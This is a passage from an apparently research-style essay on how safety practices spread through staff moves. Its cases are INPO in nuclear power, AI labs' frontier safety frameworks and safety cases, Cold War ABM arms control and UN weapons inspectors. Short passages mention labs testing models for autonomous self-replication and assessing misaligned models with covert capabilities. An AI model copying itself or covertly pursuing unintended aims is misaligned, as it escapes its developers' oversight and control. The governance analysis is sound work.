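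INPO also borrowed staff from the companies it inspected. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry, described inspection teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest had joined for that one inspection. Those who joined for a single inspection could not inspect their own utility's plants. They spent weeks looking closely at how another company ran its reactors, then returned to their own utility. By 2010 more than 13,000 people had done this.

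Safety improved. In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2010 it had none. Workers' collective radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

But the utilities had other reasons to improve. Every year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out a grade for each plant, from one (the best) to five. An executive whose plant got a four had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurance company charged lower premiums for plants with top grades, and a utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could close a plant.

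The regulator's power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors and standards were not enough to make the owner fix serious problems. Starting in December 1984, the inspectors reported problems that included employees asleep on the job, and they followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The plant kept running until the NRC shut it down in 1987, more than two years after the first report. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

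Nobody has measured how much each influence contributed. The insurance, the grades and the naval staff reached the whole industry within a few years of each other, so no group of plants had one without the others. But an earlier attempt to spread the navy's standards gives a rough comparison. In the 1960s Milton Shaw, one of Rickover's best managers, took over civilian reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, the government body then in charge of nuclear power. He brought in former colleagues and made the navy's engineering and quality standards available to civilian projects. But he had no regulatory authority, and *The Influence of Nautilus and Naval Nuclear Power on Civilian Nuclear Power* (2004), a talk published by the Naval Submarine League, describes strong resistance. Companies saw the standards as a way for the government to control them, and even the commission's own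 regulators were reluctant to make them binding.

The comparison is imperfect, because many utilities in the 1960s knew little about nuclear technology and might have struggled to meet the standards anyway. Still, it suggests that the naval staff couldn't have changed the industry without the pressure that followed the accident. The pressure probably wouldn't have been enough without them either. Some plants at first doubted that INPO's inspectors knew enough to judge them, and INPO responded by hiring people with long operating experience. Without such inspectors, neither the executives nor the insurer would have had much reason to trust the grades.

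Shared background may also have won INPO favours from government. Pate recalled that in 1989 the Energy Department ordered INPO to stop planning an international nuclear organisation. He called the Energy Secretary, another retired admiral from Rickover's programme, at home on a Saturday, and on Monday he left the department with a signed retraction. Pate doubted that a minister would have done so much for the head of a small company without that shared background. Two more admirals from the programme chaired the NRC in succession, and both supported INPO. Critics thought the NRC was far too friendly to the industry in those years. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight titled its report *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* after a 1987 remark by an NRC official. The official was complaining about pressure from industry, so the remark is not evidence that naval friendships were to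 blame.

High grades could also mislead. The NRC rated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio among the top performers shortly before workers there found, in 2002, that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

### When the hire changes the organisation, and when it changes the hire

Suppose two testers leave the UK institute for the same AI lab, and both believe a release should wait for test results. The lab puts one in charge of approving releases, with written authority to delay them. The other joins a team of 40 whose bonuses depend on launching on time.

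The first tester is in roughly the same position as Kraatz and Moore's college presidents. She can change what the lab does before changing anyone's mind, and if the lab hired her for her views, some of its leaders already agree with her. She is even more likely to succeed if she brings several colleagues who share the norm, as INPO's naval officers did, or if the lab is new and has few habits of its own. An outside body that can penalize the lab for ignoring her would also help, because without one her authority lasts only as long as the chief executive supports it.

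The second tester is more likely to adopt the lab's norms than to change them. She is outnumbered, her colleagues lose money when they follow her example, and she depends on them for help and company every day. If one of them skips a test and nothing bad happens, she sees that too. Regular contact with former colleagues at the institute may help her keep her view, and so may being on secondment, since she would know she was going back. She may also quit, like the honest financial advisers, and leave the team with nobody who thinks a launch should wait.

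It may be hard to tell from outside which tester has had an effect. While the first tester is still there, the lab may delay releases only because she insists. A better time to check is a year after she leaves, when a model is ready to launch but its test results are late.

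## How safety policies and testing methods spread among AI organisations

Written policies are easier to trace than beliefs, because organisations date them and sometimes thank the people who helped. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties specified model capabilities to specified safeguards. For example, a lab might promise that if a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the lab will not release it until it can block such requests, and will protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. No lab had published a framework before September 2023, but twelve companies had done so by December 2025.

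A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms, but AI organisations took them up only recently. People who changed jobs played a part in the history of both practices, but it is harder to tell whether the practices would have spread anyway.

### The first framework

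Responsible scaling policies took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, now METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the content and design. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Chris Painter, now METR's president, helped with framing and language. Under their scheme, a developer decides in advance which test results would make it unsafe to continue, how and when to run the tests, and what protection each capability requires. It also commits to pause if the protection isn't ready, and lets outsiders check that it is keeping its commitments. The three hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if the tests found something dangerous.

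Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals publicly explained the general idea. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing and of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities.

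ARC Evals' influence is clearest in Anthropic's tests. One trigger for Anthropic's third safety level was early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined these signs as an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks, and developed the tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

People carried the practice into Anthropic as advisers, and none of the three people METR credits worked there at the time. But former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic (VentureBeat, *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks*), and Christiano had worked with several of them at OpenAI. Those ties may have made Anthropic more willing to listen.

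### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

Meanwhile, the British government was preparing its November 2023 summit. In September Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day the government published a list of nine recommended practices. The first, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled ARC Evals' idea. Under it, companies would set out in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause.

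In its reply, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", saying that capabilities can jump without an increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. This reason is weak, because METR and Anthropic had both defined scaling to include such improvements. OpenAI may simply not have wanted to use its main rival's term. It also had some relevant experience of its own from running a board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of either company's most capable models and had already reviewed GPT-4.

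OpenAI published the framework on 18 December. The head of its preparedness team, Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented the project as an attempt to give the field a scientific basis, as Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported. The framework used new terminology, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* described it as structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline.

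Google DeepMind's version came out on 17 May 2024, the week before the next summit, in Seoul. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that it followed the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. Allan Dafoe had helped to found GovAI with Leung before they went to separate labs. Like Christiano and Anthropic's founders, they had worked together years earlier, and a count of recent job moves would miss that connection.

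### Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. Irving, a former lab researcher, had just started at the UK institute. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that officials asked him to help with the wording of the agreement to get the technical details right, but he doesn't say what he changed.

The signatories were due to publish by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. Its list of 8 February 2025 included eight companies, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Updates*. The total later reached twelve. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that didn't cover severe risks from advanced models, according to METR's *Frontier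 AI Safety Policies*.

Rules followed in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July, commits the companies that sign it to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that none of their models has reached. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, and that the principles behind these policies helped to inform the European code, the Californian law and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and DeepMind took eight months. Politicians were already discussing responsible scaling by September 2023, when only one company had a policy. METR pointed that month to a press release from a California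 state senator and a speech by Donelan.

### What the frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies. All of them include safeguards for released models, some kind of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, although these are the core of the original idea, and eight state conditions for halting development.

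Only seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. This commitment depends more on unwritten skill than the other elements do, since a tester has to know when a model could have done better, whereas a paragraph about accountability is easy to copy. The five companies without the commitment may lack that skill, but they are mostly smaller or newer developers and may have left it out for other reasons.

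The frameworks also cover different risks. Cohere's deals with malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are very different from the catastrophes ARC Evals had in mind. Even the three labs that started early have changed their lists of risks considerably.

| Lab | Risks covered at first (2023–24) | Risks covered by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic misuse, for example for biological weapons; autonomous replication | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
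| OpenAI | Cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical and biological threats; autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |

The three labs' safety policies all began with autonomy as a main heading. By late 2025 all three covered AI that speeds up AI research, and none listed autonomy as a separate area. The labs may have copied each other or taken the same advice, but each could also have reached the same conclusion independently, because they were building similar models that were getting better at programming. OpenAI and Google DeepMind diverged on persuasion. OpenAI dropped it, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

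Similar wording is better evidence of contact when the wording is unusual. In a post, ARC Evals used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. OpenAI used the same phrase a month later, and the start-up Magic later put it in its own policy. The three organisations are unlikely to have come up with it separately. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all use "high" and "critical" as grades of risk, but this is weaker evidence because any risk manager might choose those words.

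### Anthropic rewrites its policy

The clearest case of a person changing a safety framework by changing jobs happened in 2025 and 2026, when Karnofsky helped make Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy less strict. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies, and he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it. He joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he pushed for the change for about a year, led the work on the new version and takes "significant responsibility" for it.

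Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for the most capable models are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

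The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and points out that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them. Karnofsky replies to such criticism that he always saw the first policy as a draft to improve on, and that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat it as sacred. METR's original post did allow a developer to carry on if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it had exhausted the alternatives and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone down the second condition.

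Anthropic might have changed the policy without him. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the security it would soon need. But he had a senior role, a mandate to work on the policy and a settled view of what was wrong with it, and the policy changed in the way he wanted. Without seeing the drafts, we are unlikely to find much stronger evidence of his personal influence.

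Karnofsky also reports that people at Anthropic disagreed about whether its third security level required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. If colleagues could interpret one policy differently, two companies with nearly identical wording in their policies may well follow different practices.

Other labs may now follow Anthropic in weakening their safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* predicts that the new version will influence other companies, and warns that some may use it as an excuse. Labs could weaken their commitments in this way without hiring anyone from Anthropic.

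### Safety cases

Suppose a lab wants to release a model that knows enough biology to be dangerous. If a tester finds no problems, that shows only that those particular tests found none. In a safety case, the lab has to argue that the release is safe enough, and set out its claims and evidence so that a reviewer can challenge each one. It might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests, that people rarely trick it into answering, and that the lab would quickly notice and ban anyone who did. If the evidence for one claim is poor, the reviewer can see how much of the argument depends on it.

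By Irving's account, the UK institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after he joined from Google DeepMind, and safety cases made up roughly 80% of his technical advising at first. The institute later split the team into several because different risks called for different kinds of work. Developers agree on the danger of biological misuse and have defences that the institute can try to break, whereas experts still disagree about how plausible loss of control is.

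The timing suggests that Irving mattered, but there is little sign that he brought safety cases with him from Google DeepMind. Dragan and colleagues' announcement of the company's framework, published a month after he joined the institute, describes tests and plans for safeguards but doesn't mention safety cases. By September 2025, safety cases were part of the company's policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an appropriate level, and requires one for models that reach certain capability thresholds, with a review before release. If Irving's move had anything to do with this, the practice seems to have spread from the institute to the lab he had left. The institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind is an equally good explanation.

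The idea of a safety case was also available from other sources. British law has required operators of offshore oil platforms to submit safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, so the civil service had little need for an AI researcher to explain the idea. In September 2023, Anthropic wrote in its first safety policy that higher safety levels might require "affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which it thought was generally impossible to provide at the time. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published a paper on how to write safety cases for advanced AI.

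Anthropic later moved towards safety cases, though no known hire explains the change. The part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, is structured much like a safety case. It builds a core argument from eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and ends with limitations and an overall assessment. METR published a review of that part in October 2026. Regular reviews like this can also spread habits of argument, because a lab learns what its reviewer will accept.

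The form of safety policies has spread more easily than the standard for what counts as safe enough. Google DeepMind's safety cases may take into account whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since DeepMind's own model would then add less risk. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out this reasoning for its safety levels, writing that other companies' dangerous models did not make its own acceptable.

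### People against the other explanations

The known careers don't fit the view that safety frameworks spread mainly through staff moves. If they had, labs should have hired people from ARC Evals or Anthropic before publishing their own. Barnes and Christiano left OpenAI before the idea existed, and Madry came to OpenAI from a university. Leung left OpenAI two months before it had a framework, so she can't have taken a finished one to the UK institute. Less prominent people may have moved at the right time without outsiders noticing.

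Christiano's own move is a counterexample. He has the best claim to have designed the framework, and in 2024 he went to work for the US government. The federal government did not go on to require frameworks, and in February 2026 Anthropic was still complaining that safety had gained no real traction at the federal level. California passed a law without having hired him. The comparison is a little unfair to Christiano, because the US institute had no power to regulate. Milton Shaw had the same difficulty with his naval standards in the 1960s.

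Of the explanations for this spread, political pressure is the one best supported by timing. Six companies published safety policies within weeks of a minister's request, Google DeepMind published its framework days before one summit, and a group of companies followed just before the next. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates published frameworks after signing commitments at the Seoul summit, and neither is known to have recruited from the labs or evaluators that developed the idea of such frameworks. But companies tend to save announcements for summits, so the pressure may have affected when some of them published rather than whether they did.

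Government testing bodies spread in a similar way. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the British, American and Japanese institutes all made testing advanced models central to their work, and that the preparations for Britain's 2023 summit had heavily influenced all three. Singapore gave the job to an existing centre. These governments had to recruit testers, but they adopted the institute model through diplomacy.

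Testing agreements probably best explain the odd phrase about replication. OpenAI had given ARC early access to GPT-4 to test the model's ability to replicate itself, months before either organisation had written about frameworks. The two staffs had to agree on what they were testing. OpenAI may instead have taken the phrase from ARC Evals' post, but it had less need to.

Publication must account for a good deal of the later spread. In 2025 Google DeepMind listed the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry association as sources for the wider discussion that informed its framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template with sample language and blanks for companies to fill in, and anyone may copy it without permission. METR drew it mainly from the European code. Companies that use the template will have matching sentences even if their staff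 have never met, so matching sentences written after August 2025 are poor evidence of personal contact.

The effect of competition is harder to identify. Anthropic hoped from the start for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have the better safety policy. OpenAI followed within three months, but it was also responding to a request from the British government. The effect of competition may be clearer in the retreat from safety commitments, since Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for no longer binding itself unilaterally.

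Since the Californian law took effect in January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework regardless of who works for them. Their new frameworks are therefore almost no evidence of how the idea spreads. The useful evidence comes from the two and a half years before the law took effect and from elements the law doesn't require.

A few well-connected people seem to have been essential at the start, when somebody had to invent the framework and persuade a first company to try it. They did this mostly by advising. The framework then spread mainly through governments and published documents. Job moves seem to have mattered more for safety cases, but the evidence for this is one man's arrival at one institute, and he doesn't say whether the team was his idea.

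### Evidence that would settle it

The UK institute's planning papers from the winter of 2023–24 would be the most useful evidence on how safety cases spread. The institute knew Irving was coming about four months before he started. If officials were planning a safety case team before they approached him, they probably hired him to carry out a decision they had already made. If the plan first appears in a note he wrote after he arrived, the evidence for his influence is much stronger.

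To test whether staff movement spreads safety frameworks, a researcher would need the job histories of the safety staff at all twenty Seoul signatories. She could then check whether companies that had hired from METR, Anthropic or another early adopter published frameworks sooner than similar companies that hadn't. But twenty companies is a small sample, and company size could distort the comparison because large companies both hire more people and have more lawyers to write policies. She would learn more by checking whether rarer elements, such as the commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, appeared in a company's next revision after someone with that experience joined.

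Unpublished drafts would be even better evidence. If a phrase or mistake appears only in one lab's internal draft and later turns up in another organisation's policy, it can't have been copied from the published version. Somebody must have passed it on, either by changing jobs or by talking to a colleague elsewhere, and the dates of the drafts might show which.

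## Experts and inspectors in nuclear and chemical arms control

Historians of nuclear arms control have seen internal papers of a kind that AI labs and institutes have not yet released. In the 1990s the political scientist Matthew Evangelista worked in the Moscow archives of the Communist Party, the foreign ministry and the Academy of Sciences, according to the introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* by Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019). Those papers and participants' memories help show how an idea that American academics worked out around 1960 became part of a 1972 treaty between the superpowers.

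The people who spread the idea formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts whom governments consult. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on such networks, lists four things their members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and the kind of policy they want. Members may come from several professions, and a profession whose members disagree about policy doesn't qualify.

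In Haas's account, leaders turn to such experts when they are unsure what to do, often after a crisis. Experts may get a hearing just by giving advice, but their views are more likely to have a lasting effect if some of them gain power inside ministries, where those views can become part of routine government work.

### From RAND to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Some American strategists came to think that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, could make nuclear war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still fire 100 missiles back, enough to ruin the attacker's cities, so neither side dares to start. Now suppose one country builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles. It would be little use against all 1,000, but it could stop the 100 left after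 a surprise attack. The undefended country would want more missiles, and in a crisis both would have a reason to fire first. By this reasoning, both countries are safer if neither can block retaliation.

*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the theory and practice of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community. Some of its members worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, where Albert Wohlstetter's studies had made analysts worry about how many bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack. Others were physicists and social scientists at universities, especially Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Jerome Wiesner of MIT, had directed the staff of a government study of defence against nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence could really protect the American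 people in a global nuclear war.

Several of these people then took government jobs. When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, he made Wiesner his science adviser, and the RAND economists Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven went to the Pentagon to work for Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to turn arms control into a theory, stayed at Harvard and gave advice from there.

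Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began holding the Pugwash conferences in 1957. In conversations in 1964, American scientists told Soviet ones that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems wouldn't stop a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. The Soviet participants did not accept this at first. According to von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), two of the most senior, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government to accept it. Von Hippel is a physicist who took part in similar exchanges in the 1980s, so he may have been inclined to view them favourably.

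The Soviet leadership took years to accept limits on missile defence. When McNamara urged such limits at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered that defence was moral and attack was not. Formal talks began in 1969. The treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend only two sites, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each.

| Step | How the idea travelled |
|---|---|
| From RAND and the universities to the Kennedy administration | Job moves, plus outside advice |
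| From American to Soviet scientists | Meetings |
| From Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders | Advice from people who kept their scientific posts |
| From one government to the other | Official negotiation |

Job moves mattered only within the United States. The idea spread across a heavily guarded political border without anyone having to change employers, but the same small groups had to keep meeting for years.

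### Access to Soviet leaders

Soviet scientists could not campaign in public or lobby a parliament, so their influence depended on reaching a few powerful people. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista's study of Soviet policy on missile defence, nuclear tests and conventional forces, concluded that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial role because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Evangelista had given the core of this argument in a 1994 conversation, which Spencer wrote up in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He said that outsiders had difficulty reaching the top Soviet leaders, but that if they did and their ideas caught on, the government would carry out those ideas.

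The last Soviet years offer a rough test of this argument. After 1989 the Communist Party lost its monopoly of power, and the scientists could say and do much more. Evangelista (1995), in *The Paradox of State Strength*, found that they nevertheless became less effective at getting policies adopted, because the leaders they had persuaded no longer controlled the outcome. Their influence should have grown if it had depended mainly on freedom to argue. Much else changed in those years, including the economy, so it is hard to isolate the cause.

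A smaller episode shows how useful a personal connection can be. In early 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed placing earthquake sensors in the United States and the Soviet Union to show that outsiders could detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet foreign ministry considered this unacceptable. The Americans then approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, had a personal relationship with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Velikhov and von Hippel arranged a workshop in Moscow that May, and less than two months later American seismologists were recording data 100 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. By 1989, according to Physics Today, Velikhov was a personal adviser to Gorbachev.

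Velikhov had also inherited Artsimovich's job as head of the Soviet fusion programme and Millionshchikov's at the Academy, which had given the two men their standing. Some of his influence therefore probably came from these posts, and a less energetic successor might have had much of it too.

Experts with access to government also faced controls. Evangelista's notes cite Communist Party files from 1957 and 1960 in which the party's secretariat dealt with Soviet participation in scientists' meetings on nuclear tests. American delegates sometimes stayed in close touch with the White House, partly because this made the Russians take them more seriously. But in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the US arms control agency's advisory board to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash. Experts who accept a government role may therefore lose the freedom to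 talk to the other side, even as they may gain influence at home.

### Other explanations for the treaty

Both governments had good reasons to sign the ABM Treaty whatever the scientists thought. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly. In 1969 the US Senate split evenly over whether to build a system, and the vice president broke the tie. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that American engineers would build a better system than its own. A sceptic could argue that leaders listened to the arms controllers only once the advice suited them, and would otherwise have found different experts.

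Haas takes this objection seriously but replies that leaders sometimes don't know what their interests are. They need some idea of them before they can choose convenient advice, and on an unfamiliar problem they may get it from the experts. Kosygin's answer in 1967 fits this, because he didn't yet see a ban on defences as in his country's interest. But three months after that summit, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system. The Soviet leaders may have changed their minds because of the American programme, and used the scientists' reasoning mainly to explain a decision they would have made anyway.

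It would be easier to judge the scientists' influence on the ABM Treaty if we knew what Soviet leaders thought each option would cost. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that research on the end of the Cold War contains dozens of complex models of how ideas mattered but only a few simple accounts of economic and other material pressures. They were writing about the 1980s, but the same imbalance in research on the ABM Treaty would make the scientists' role look larger than it was.

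Experts can also agree on a conclusion that is wrong. In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. When diplomats opened negotiations that autumn, the Americans presented new evidence that the network might have to be larger. The Soviet side doubted that a government would change its position on such a matter for purely scientific reasons, and became suspicious.

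Critics say the arms controllers made a bigger mistake in assuming that Soviet leaders would come to accept their own vulnerability once they understood the American argument for it. After 1972 the Soviet Union built large, accurate missiles that could threaten American ones in their silos, and some American critics concluded that it was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989.

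The treaty could still work if Soviet leaders rejected the theory behind it, as long as they preferred its limits to an open arms race. American satellites could count the launch sites, and neither country built the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. Some of the critics also made errors. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B told the CIA that it was underestimating the Soviet threat, but the panel itself overestimated several Soviet weapons programmes. Adler also describes the arms controllers as several factions that had joined forces against common rivals, so they disagreed among themselves more than the word "community" suggests. Still, neither side of the dispute was free of groupthink.

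The ABM Treaty is only one case, even if the experts were decisive in 1972. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most research on these networks has looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A reader commenting on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an online essay about unofficial diplomacy, raised the related concern that choosing the treaty because it is a famous success reveals little about how often such meetings succeed. Evangelista addressed this problem by comparing several issues and periods, including times when the scientists were absent or the policy stayed hard-line. This is better than studying a single success, though his cases all come from one country. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, adds less successful cases, in which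 a network of scientists and strategists supported joint programmes and many of them eventually faltered.

### When the experts lost

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down, partly from space. He had consulted very few scientists. Most independent physicists who studied the plan doubted that it would work. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to judge whether laser and particle-beam weapons could do the job.

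Soviet scientists now tried to teach Americans the lesson about missile defence that Americans had taught them in the 1960s. Velikhov set up a committee that met American experts of every opinion, including Edward Teller, a prominent supporter of missile defence. In 1986 the committee published a book arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat space weapons for much less than it would cost the United States to build them. Some Soviet citizens wanted its authors prosecuted for giving away secrets. According to von Hippel, the committee had a negligible direct effect on the American debate.

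It had more effect in the Soviet Union, where it helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a matching system. That weakened SDI supporters' claim that the Soviet Union would build one first. Even so, the American programme kept its name and its budget of billions of dollars a year until 1993, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

The scientists who opposed SDI had the better technical case and easy access to newspapers and Congress. Their opponents had the same access, as well as the support of the president, the weapons laboratories and companies with contracts to protect. Haas finds a similar limit in a study of postwar economic planning in the same journal issue, where expert agreement prevailed only on matters removed from what he calls "the political whirl". AI experts who favour testing before release are closer to the position of SDI's critics than to Velikhov's,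 because they can speak freely but so can the companies and officials who disagree with them.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

Advisers can do their work while paid by almost anyone, but the United Nations learned in Iraq that people will ask who pays an inspector, because she has to report facts that governments will dispute.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It needed staff within weeks. Very few people knew how to recognise a nerve gas plant or take apart a missile warhead, and most of those who did worked for governments. The commission also had no regular UN budget at first. It therefore borrowed most of its experts from national governments, which usually kept paying them.

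These loans gave UNSCOM skills it could hardly have bought. In under eight years it supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent, and it exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. It also relied on governments for spy-plane photographs, intelligence reports and listening equipment.

Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM's inspectors were spies. In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi radio messages to learn how officials were hiding weapons. The units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same messages could help a government find him. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation for its own spying. In March The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping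 equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the commission. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had spied for anyone. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

The danger for UNSCOM was that the governments lending it experts had their own plans for Iraq, the country under inspection. INPO's rule that kept visiting nuclear inspectors away from their own utility's plants would not have helped, because UNSCOM's borrowed experts weren't inspecting their own countries. An AI lab that lends a tester to a government institute could have a similar interest in what the tester learns about a rival, even if she never works with her own lab's models.

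In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. The UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. A share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the commission, so it didn't have to ask governments to pay its staff. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, also changed the rule on intelligence so that UNMOVIC would accept it from governments but not give them any in return.

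Critics feared that a commission built this way would lose the people who best understood how Iraq deceived inspectors. But UNMOVIC hired some UNSCOM veterans and trained several hundred inspectors whom it could call up from their regular jobs, some of them in government. It conducted more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, despite strong American claims that Iraq had them. After the invasion, a large American search found none either.

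UNMOVIC's refusal to confirm the claims of the Security Council's most powerful member is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show that the employment contracts were the reason. Blix's stubbornness may have mattered as much, and UNSCOM's borrowed staff had never faced the same test. Direct employment also wouldn't have prevented the hidden equipment of the 1990s, which depended on who supplied the machines.

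### Seven years at the chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has checked compliance with the worldwide ban on chemical weapons since 1997. It hires its inspectors directly and limits how long they can stay. In 1999 its member states decided that it would offer no permanent careers and that most professional staff could serve no more than seven years in total. From 2003 it had to replace about a seventh of these staff every year.

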